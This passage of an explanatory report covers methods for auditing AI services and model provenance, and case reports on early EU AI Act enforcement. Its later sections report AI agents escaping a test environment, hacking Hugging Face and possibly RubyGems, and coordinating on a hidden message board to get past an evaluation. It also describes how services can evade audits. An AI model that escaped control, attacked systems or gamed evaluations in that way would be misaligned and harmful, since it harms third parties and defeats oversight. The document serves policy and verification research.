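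The checker therefore has to compare patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The checker sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy, usually the published weights running on the checker's own machines. The checker then estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

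MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two separate answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. The first two terms measure how similar answers from the same source are, and the last term subtracts how similar answers from different sources are. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, the terms cancel and the distance is zero.

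Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no". The reference answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and the service 60 per cent. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The chances of a match are:

- two answers from the reference: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
- two answers from the service: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
- one answer from each: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

MMD² = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08

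In practice, the checker doesn't know the true percentages and sees only a sample, which may be misleading by chance. Suppose the checker collects ten answers from each source and gets eight "yes" answers from the reference and six from the service. The usual estimate, which never compares an answer with itself, is about −0.009, which is no sign of a difference even though the sample matches the true percentages exactly.

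A permutation test shows how large an estimated distance must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. The checker pools all 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the distance, many times over. If the service runs the model it claims to, the real split should look like a typical random one. In this example, about 63 per cent of random splits produce a gap at least as large as eight against six, so the checker has no good reason to suspect the service. With 100 answers from each source, 80 and 60 of them "yes", only about 0.3 per cent of splits would produce a gap that large, and the checker could be fairly confident that the service differs.

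Two long answers almost never match word for word, so Gao and colleagues use a similarity function, k, that counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. They tried it on quantized models and on models altered to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text. With 25 prompts, answers of up to 50 tokens and about ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4 per cent. The test also detected a small Llama model more than half the time after one round of light fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much less likely to detect the mildest quantization.

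Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offered by nine companies in summer 2024, each running one of four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon's four. Every service from Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the code is public, so sceptics can repeat the work.

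A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. The company may have quantized the model or wrapped the customer's prompt in a different template. Either way, the test results in the developer's model card may no longer describe what customers get. Answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

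### Replaying the computation

A checker who holds the weights can detect smaller differences by replaying the service's computation than by comparing patterns of answers. Common software picks each token by adding random numbers to the model's scores for the possible tokens and taking the highest total. A starting number, the seed, determines all of these random numbers. If the checker knows the seed the service uses, they can feed the finished answer through the reference copy and work out which token should have come next at every point.

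Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens match when the service is honest. When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far its total fell below the expected token's. Rounding errors usually produce small gaps, while a changed model tends to produce more and larger ones. The method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. For one larger Qwen model, ordinary differences between types of computer hid the smallest changes unless the checker used the same hardware as the service.

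With the randomness off, the checker doesn't need a seed, so anyone with the weights can use the method without the company's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq and Silicon Flow behaved roughly as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest company could evade this check by serving the real model only to customers who turn the randomness off.

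A service can also send the checker a compressed record of the model's internal numbers with each answer. With this record, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. However, the record shows only that the right model processed the text at some point. A company could generate the text with a cheaper model and then run it through the right one, although that would cancel much of the saving.

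All of these replay methods require the checker to have the model's weights and to trust that the reference copy is genuine, which a published hash can confirm for an open-weight model. The methods work well for open-weight models running on other companies' servers. For a closed model, only the developer or someone else with access to the weights can use these methods. The developer could use them to find its own bugs, and an auditor on its premises could replay a random sample of customer traffic.

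### Resellers and closed services

Customers who buy a closed model through a reseller can sometimes check it without the weights by comparing it with the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in places where the official service is unavailable. It found 17 such services, which had been used in 187 research papers.

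Zhang and colleagues audited 24 model offerings from three of these resellers. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a fixed set of questions and identifies the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 offerings matched a model other than the one advertised. Some sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, though the tool can be wrong about which model replaced the advertised one. In a trial on six services whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, compared with 19 per cent for the MMD test. At that false alarm rate, 24 honest offerings would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance is a poor explanation for eleven.

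Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that a model can pass an identity test and still behave differently through a reseller than on its developer's own service. The fingerprinting tool identified the model correctly at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84 per cent on Google's service. In one test of resistance to harmful requests, its harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Researchers who had evaluated the model through a reseller would therefore have published a safety result that was too favourable to Google. Different settings may explain these gaps.

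More recent methods make such audits cheaper. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds fingerprints from one-word answers and needs at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions the paper classifies as financially tempting, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself.

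All of this assumes that the developer's own service is genuine. If customers doubt that too, they have no outside reference left. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) concludes that statistical audits of a closed model can only compare the service with its own past answers. This can reveal that something changed between March and April, for example, but it can't show that the March version was the one described in the system card. A customer who notices a change still has to ask the developer what changed.

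Passing a test also doesn't prove much if the company wants to deceive. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the MMD test lost its power when a service mixed genuine and substituted answers. A service can also recognise well-known test questions and treat them differently. In the same paper's experiments, programs trained to distinguish a model's text from its quantized version's text did no better than chance. The probabilities a model assigned to its words were a stronger signal, but many services don't reveal them, and the checker again needs the weights for comparison.

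### Finding a model's parent from its answers

A developer may fine-tune someone else's model and present the result as its own, or a company may lose track of which models its products are based on. This matters for safety because a derivative can inherit its parent's flaws. It can also inherit licence terms, which Xu and colleagues showed are often missing from the derivative's public description. Provenance tests try to determine whether one model was derived from another. They normally count a model as derived if it was made by modifying another model's weights, and as unrelated if it was trained separately from scratch.

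*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model is derived from another using only the models' answers. The tester gives the suspect and the possible parent the same random pieces of text and counts how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the tester repeats the comparison with a set of control models that are clearly not the parent. The tester concludes that the suspect is a derivative only if it agrees with the possible parent more often than with every control by a statistically significant margin, after correcting for the number of comparisons. For example, a gap between 600 matches in 1,000 prompts with the possible parent and 450 with the closest control would almost never arise by chance.

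The test found 80 to 90 per cent of the parent-child pairs among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it identified were correct. This is accurate enough to justify an investigation, but not to settle whether one model came from another. The share of correct identifications would also be lower in a large collection where few models were related. The models tested had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open-weight models, so the test's accuracy on frontier models is uncertain.

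The choice of controls also affects the result. Two medical models may agree unusually often because both learned from the same textbooks. If the controls are all general chatbots, the tester could mistake this agreement for a sign of shared ancestry. Heavy retraining can cause the opposite error by hiding a real connection. Nikolić and colleagues did not test against people trying to disguise a model's origin.

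This test doesn't require access to any weights, so it can work even if the suspect or the parent is closed, as long as both are available through services. The tester has to trust that those services run the models they advertise. By contrast, *Stemma* (2026) uses the parent's internal probabilities to design the questions but needs only text from the suspect, and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes similar access. A closed developer could use such a method to check whether a rival's product derives from its own stolen weights, but an outsider would lack the access to the parent needed to run the same check.

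### Finding a model's parent from its weights

Weights give much stronger evidence. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small calculating units, and an engineer can swap two of them, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. Every new model starts from random numbers, so the 57th unit in one would resemble the 57th in another only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them.

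*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models are related. A program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units sit in the same positions. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is effectively a random shuffle, so the researchers can calculate exactly how likely the observed agreement in positions would be by chance, whatever data the models' developers used.

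The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2. The test still worked on a derivative that had gone through 750 billion tokens of further training. This was 37.5 per cent of the original amount, slightly more than the one-third share at which the European Commission normally treats whoever modifies a model as a provider in their own right. A regulator might therefore be able to trace the origin of a model even after modifications large enough to trigger this rule.

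Someone who rearranges the units after fine-tuning can defeat this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that first realigns the units and can compare models with different architectures. It no longer gives exact probabilities, but in their experiments it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones. It could also identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

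Neither version of the test detects distillation. A distilled model starts from its own random initial weights, so the test correctly shows that its weights are independent, but it may still have learned many of the other model's abilities and faults. A regulator would need the developer's data records to discover this.

The tester needs access to both sets of weights but doesn't have to trust either developer. If both models are open-weight, anyone can download them and run the test. If a closed model may be a derivative of an open-weight one, an auditor can take the public weights to the closed developer's premises, run the test there and leave with only the result. If both models are closed, two competitors would have to let the same neutral party examine their weights, which will probably take a lawsuit.

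Developers can also put a watermark in a model's weights, but they have to do so before release. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from fingerprinting, which relies on features a model already has. For example, a developer might train its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, then later put that question to a suspected copy, even a closed one. The developer should record the secret with a third party so that nobody can accuse it of inventing the watermark afterwards. Further training may remove the watermark. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can remove a related kind of mark, one built into the weights to label a model's output as AI-generated.

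### Checking what went into training

A checker who knows a model's ancestry still knows little about its training data. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers' statements about training data in model cards tended to be general and unverifiable. Zingg and colleagues similarly noted that publishing a fully open model's data does not prove that the weights came from it.

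A developer can establish the link by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and recording which data it used between them. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains how a checker could use such a record in a scheme called proof of learning. The checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training on the listed data and sees whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. If it doesn't, the record is false or incomplete.

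Repeating every stretch of training would take as much computation as training the model again, so the checker picks a few at random. Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 stretches and lies about 50 of them. A checker who repeats 20 has about a 64 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 50 (1 − 0.95^20). If the developer lied about only one, the chance is 2 per cent. Spot checks are therefore better for checking claims about most of the data than a claim that the developer never used a particular document.

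*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extends the idea. It defines a "proof of training data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a checker what data produced a set of weights. Such a procedure could also verify how much computation the developer used, which the legal thresholds in the EU and the American states depend on.

"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes two ways to check a developer's record of the data it trained a model on. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed it will use in training, so it can't try many seeds and pick one that makes a false record look plausible. The second uses the fact that a model temporarily remembers recent training examples unusually well. If the developer says it trained on a certain article between two checkpoints,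 the later checkpoint should do noticeably better on that article than on similar ones it has not seen. A checker can test this without repeating the training. In the paper's experiments, the procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to fake a record, including every attack then known against proof of learning, an earlier method for proving that a developer had trained a model.

If a developer claims that its data contained no dangerous biology, a checker could search the listed data, repeat some stretches of training to see whether the list is accurate, and test checkpoints for memorized text from well-known virology papers. These checks would provide far better evidence than the developer's word, though a small amount of hidden data could still go undetected.

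Besides the final weights, the checker needs the checkpoints, the data and the training code. An ordinary open-weight release includes none of these, so outsiders can check it hardly any better than a closed model. A fully open developer could publish its checkpoints along with its data and code, so that anyone could do the check. Other developers would have to give a trusted checker access, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that they may be reluctant to reveal so much for commercial reasons.

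### Hash commitments

A developer can make its records harder to falsify without showing them to anyone by publishing only the hash of a dataset, checkpoint or test log. The hash reveals practically nothing about a large file. If an inspector later asks for the log, the developer must produce the original or admit that it can't. This costs almost nothing and works equally well for open and closed models. It would suit laws such as California's, which require developers to keep unredacted records for years.

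But a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed. A developer can publish the hash of a false log, or publish the hash of the model it tested and then run a different model. To rule out that substitution, a customer needs evidence of what the service's computers are doing, either from the chips themselves or from a mathematical proof.

### Secure hardware

Some chips contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter. When a program starts there, the chip can hash the software and the weights and sign the result with a key from its manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. A customer compares the hash in the attestation with the one that the developer or an independent tester published. If the hashes match, the customer knows that the service has loaded the tested model, without ever seeing the weights.

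Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without this protection. The chip produced 15 per cent fewer tokens per second with a single request and about 3 per cent fewer with 64 requests at once, which a busy commercial service could probably accept. The main obstacles are that the company has to choose to offer attestations and that outsiders need to inspect the serving software. If the software is secret, a measurement of it would reveal little about what it does with a customer's question.

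Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the service, and the service has to use suitable chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that these protocols don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), secure hardware could eventually show that a developer ran a specific safety test and got a specific result, that it didn't train on a prohibited dataset, or that its total computation stayed below a limit, but this still needs research and development before regulators could rely on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a more modest use, measuring how long chips ran and how many worked together. These measurements would help outsiders tell whether a developer had passed a legal computing threshold.

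### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A service could use one to show that an answer came from the weights it had committed to, while keeping those weights private. The customer would have to trust the cryptography and the commitment, but not the service or the chip maker.

The difficulty is cost. A language model does billions of operations for each token, and a traditional proof has to cover all of them.

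| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkTorch | Llama 2 7B | About 44 minutes per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | About 13 minutes per pass through the model |
| *FlashProve-Next*, which checks random samples | Qwen3 0.6B | About 7.5 minutes for one proof |

Karvonen and colleagues, who report the first two figures, add that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens.

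The most promising way to speed up proving is to prove only randomly selected parts of the calculation. The service first commits to a complete record of its work, so that it can't change anything later, and then proves the selected parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that opening a few entries in such a record makes proving several orders of magnitude faster. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion parameters, more than five times the size of zkLLM's largest model.

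Sampling weakens the guarantee here just as it does in spot checks on training. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the customer checks k random parts, the chance of noticing is 1 − (1 − σ)^k. With 20 checks, a service that did half the work wrongly would go undetected about one time in a million, but one that did a tenth of it wrongly would go undetected 12 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore easily catches wholesale substitution of a cheaper model but can miss small departures.

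A second weakness is that many systems prove claims about a simplified copy of the model that uses whole numbers, which cryptography handles more easily. The real service uses faster, less exact arithmetic and may give a different answer. *Seal, Then Sample* acknowledges that a proof about its simplified version is not evidence that the original run took place.

Song, an independent researcher, designed *FlashProve-Next* for closed services and tried to avoid this problem. The service runs its model as usual and records what it does, and a separate program builds the proof afterwards. The developer publishes one identifier that commits it to its weights, number formats and hidden instructions. But at the default settings, the guarantee covers only services that get at least half of the computation or half of the tokens wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as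 much proving.

Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. An ordinary processor can check an 8-megabyte proof in about a hundredth of a second. But the full system has run only on small models. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Song demonstrated only one type of check, which exposed the pieces of the weights it used. Song also lists the mathematical argument that the fastest version keeps everything else secret as unfinished. Closed frontier models are probably much larger, so their customers can't expect such proofs soon.

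Customers of open-weight models have less need for proofs of which model is running, since anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can rerun the model to check an answer. Someone without such a computer could send the same question to two hosting companies and compare the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a protocol that settles disagreements between two servers if at least one is honest. A closed model usually has no second, independent host to compare against.

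None of these inference proofs shows how a developer trained its model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* assumes the model was trained correctly. It notes that slower proofs could be acceptable for training, because a developer trains a model far less often than customers use it, but that training also takes far more computation.

Even a perfect proof of inference would not be enough to support the claim that "the model refuses requests for help with dangerous biology." An independent tester would also have to run the biology test on the committed weights and publish their identifier with the result. Customers could then use the proof to confirm that the service still used those weights. If the refusals come from a separate filter, as they often do in closed services, *FlashProve-Next* does not cover them unless the developer also commits to the filter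 and proves that it ran.

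## Case reports: what happened when the duties were put to use

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the European Union's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI models. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers an understatement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55.

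### The AI Office's two sets of questions

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, explained the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one set, on safety and security, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. These were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

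KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) applies the figure of more than 30 to all the requests, while Euractiv applies it to copyright alone. If Euractiv is right, the number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is unknown and could be much smaller.

The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others got no letter because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. No open-weight developer is confirmed as a recipient, but some very probably received letters. The EU's open-source exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-data summary, which are the subjects of the second set of questions. It would also be hard to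 list 30 developers of general-purpose models without including several that publish weights.

Anyone could have noticed that the summaries were missing, because the law requires developers to publish them. Euractiv had already reported that many developers had disclosed little or nothing about their data. Publishing the weights would not have filled this gap, and it would have settled only one of the safety questions, whether outside evaluators had access to the model. A developer that publishes its weights still has to explain how it guarded them before release.

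A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine. KIberblick adds that the Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. An answer to the AI Office and a voluntary safety document are both the company's own account of itself, and the main difference is the threat of a fine.

The Commission's tone hardened during the autumn. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying on 1 September that she was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that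 had got out of control.

The Commission then asked both companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In late November, three months after the first letters, it was still gathering information about the incidents.

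An open letter described in the same newsletter urged EU leaders to go further. Its signatories, including three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, such as those about computing power and test results.

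### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

The best-known incident began in July 2026 as a safety test of how well some OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals for the test. The models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to The Decoder, they were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

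The public learned about this in stages, which can be dated from Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*, Fortune (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who published | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | News of an intrusion, without OpenAI's name |
| 21 July | OpenAI | An admission that its own models were responsible |
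| Late July | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A 23-page report from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research organisations | Technical reports |

METR, one of the two organisations, found in its review that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed that one or two agents were involved. About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

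OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. The Act requires companies to submit such a report "without undue delay" and to describe the measures they are taking. The report is not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with METR's findings or tell whether OpenAI knew the true scale of the incident when it wrote the report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in this case but may not in future ones. The attack happened some weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, so the case is weak evidence of how companies behave under threat of a penalty.

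### Whether the duty covers a model in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies here, because the models were still in testing and OpenAI had not yet placed them on the EU market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the dispute, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts that coverage. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers.

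The Commission also made a broader claim, telling Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until they retire it. The notification rule partly supports this, because a developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins. Scannell's side can cite the Act's exemption for research, testing and development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market, and that there is no clear consensus.

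The answer matters even more for open-weight developers. While such a developer is testing an unreleased model, it holds all the logs and can still decide to keep the weights private. If Scannell is right, an escape during that period creates no duty to report, and regulators would be entitled to information only after the weights were public and nobody could withdraw them.

California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack either. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which no account of the attack mentions. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The unauthorised message board might qualify, but OpenAI could answer that hiding from an evaluation does not show a materially higher risk. The public would not see any report OpenAI did file, because California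 exempts these reports from its public-records law.

A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, asking the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. The nonprofit had little reason to rely on SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek that law's main penalties. In its suit, it states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If the case goes ahead, the nonprofit may be able to obtain internal records that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would make public.

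### The same attack with downloaded weights

In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face head Clem Delangue argues that no company working in secret will solve AI safety and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. He has an interest in this conclusion because his company makes money from shared models. The events partly support him, since the victim disclosed the breach first and an outside reviewer corrected the account of its scale. But METR needed records of what the agents had done that week, which model weights do not contain.

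If the weights had been public, other laboratories could have repeated the test in a sealed network to see how readily the model tries to escape and what prompts it to. They could not have learned how many agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Public weights would also have let anyone download a model that had just broken into a real company.

Suppose a security firm downloads an open-weight model, trains out its refusals, and runs a similar test in which the agents break into Hugging Face. Four weeks later, who can tell a regulator what happened?

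Hugging Face could again report the intrusion, but it might never learn which model or company was behind it. In July, five days passed before OpenAI made that information public. The security firm has the logs, but the AI Act's duty to report incidents falls on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The firm would become a provider only if it had used about a third of the original training compute, far more than it takes to remove refusals. Laws on data protection or network security might require the firm to report something, though not necessarily that an AI model had acted by itself.

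The model's original developer must report incidents if the model has systemic risk. However, the developer has no logs and would have to learn of the attack from the firm or the press. The AI Act therefore places the duty on the company with the least information. A rule that anyone running a highly capable model outside its developer's control must report an escape would place the duty on the right company, but would be hard to enforce if the victim cannot identify that company.

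In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its public services would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Those guardrails don't come with downloaded weights, and OpenAI did not have them in place for this test.

### The incident that OpenAI did not report

Companies may also disagree with a regulator about what counts as a serious incident. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

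OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. If that is correct, there may have been nothing to report. By the researchers' account, however, there was an attempted attack on a service that many programmers depend on, and Europe's regulator learned of it four months late. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company interprets the duty narrowly. A few days after the researchers' account, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

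OpenAI's logs should largely settle the dispute, and the AI Office can demand them. The weights would show at most that the model was capable of such an attack, which hardly anyone doubted after July. The researchers could make their case only because the registry belonged to someone else and its traffic was open to study. Outsiders would have found no evidence if the agents had misbehaved entirely inside OpenAI's network.

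In a third case, it is unclear whether a report exists. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. KIberblick writes that the Commission told Reuters two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. One of them may have confused this event with the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI did file a report. Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether it came without undue delay.

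The AI Office could easily prevent this confusion by publishing a list of incident reports with the date, company and general type of event for each, while keeping the details confidential. Attackers would learn little from it, and journalists and researchers could see which known incidents were missing.

### GLM-5.3 before and after its weights

When Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it was keeping its own promise. China's rules for public AI services did not require the delay. EU law might have required a full risk assessment before release, depending on how much computation the training took. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), but uses only some of them on each token. With 30 trillion training tokens, it would pass the EU's computation threshold if it used more than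 about 56 billion parameters per token.

Vetted security partners tried the model first, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after announcing the model. The company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation.

By 15 August, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's paid coding subscription, long before the weights were released. The staged release therefore did not keep the model's abilities from the public for two weeks. During that time, though, Z.ai could monitor how customers used the model and close their accounts, and nobody could train the refusals out on their own machines.

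Z.ai acknowledged the danger in a model card section headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", writing that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than expected and had grown most in the later stages of an attack. Cornelißen lists the company's figures. On CyberGym, which tests finding security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly above Claude Fable 5 at 83.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. On ExploitGym, which tests turning flaws into attacks, it scored 105 in the two-hour version and 130 in the six-hour version, up from its predecessor's 29 and 39. It still trailed both closed models at exploiting flaws.

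The effect of the delay is much harder to determine. Tse and colleagues' account of the release names none of the security partners and reports none of their findings. Measuring the effect of the extra two weeks would require the version from 14 August, but Z.ai published only the later one. Subscribers who saved the model's answers from the first days could make a rough comparison. If Z.ai had published a hash of the earlier weights, an inspector could have used it later to confirm that the company was supplying the right version.

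Z.ai also reported that the model had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including one in code about forty years old. This could be the strongest argument for a staged release, since the projects can fix their flaws before everyone has the model that found them. Judging that argument would require knowing how many flaws the projects had fixed by 28 August. Two weeks is a short time to fix that many, especially for projects that volunteers maintain.

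Public weights helped outsiders here, as they could not have in the OpenAI cases. Government testers in the United States and Japan could assess the model without Z.ai's permission. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards, which suggests that the extra evaluation had not made the refusals robust, though they may have been weaker before it. These results appeared too late for Z.ai to use them in deciding whether to release the weights.

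The risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai staff helped to write, would not have settled that decision. It recommends the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and standardised evaluation for models that match them. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than two leading closed models at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. The framework leaves the overall verdict to holistic judgement, so it would be hard to show that any particular release had broken it.

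### How common such failures are

These episodes show that a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents during a safety test, that a company and its critics can disagree about whether an event was serious, and that legally required summaries can go missing for a year. A victim, security researchers and reporters noticed these problems, as did a regulator once it asked.

These cases are poor evidence of how often such incidents happen. Journalists follow OpenAI and Anthropic closely, and an attack on a well-known company is more likely to become public than one on a small firm. Other companies have had similar trouble. In September, Soares reports, Google disclosed that a Gemini model taking a hacking test had got into three outside companies' computers, partly by guessing login details. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies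 in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. The AI Act's scientific panel told Virkkunen it was worried that many incidents go unreported.

Counting these incidents would require systematic records. METR has asked companies to log all of them and to investigate the causes of the worst. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents, which is a step toward such records, although each company will presumably decide what to include.

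Statisticians can estimate how many incidents such a list omits by using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a company's log contains 40 incidents and outsiders independently discover 10, of which 8 are in the log. The log then seems to contain about 80 per cent of all incidents, which implies a true total of about 50. In practice the estimate would probably be too low, because the company and outsiders would tend to notice the same conspicuous attacks. In the RubyGems case, the two sides would first have to agree on whether there was an incident.

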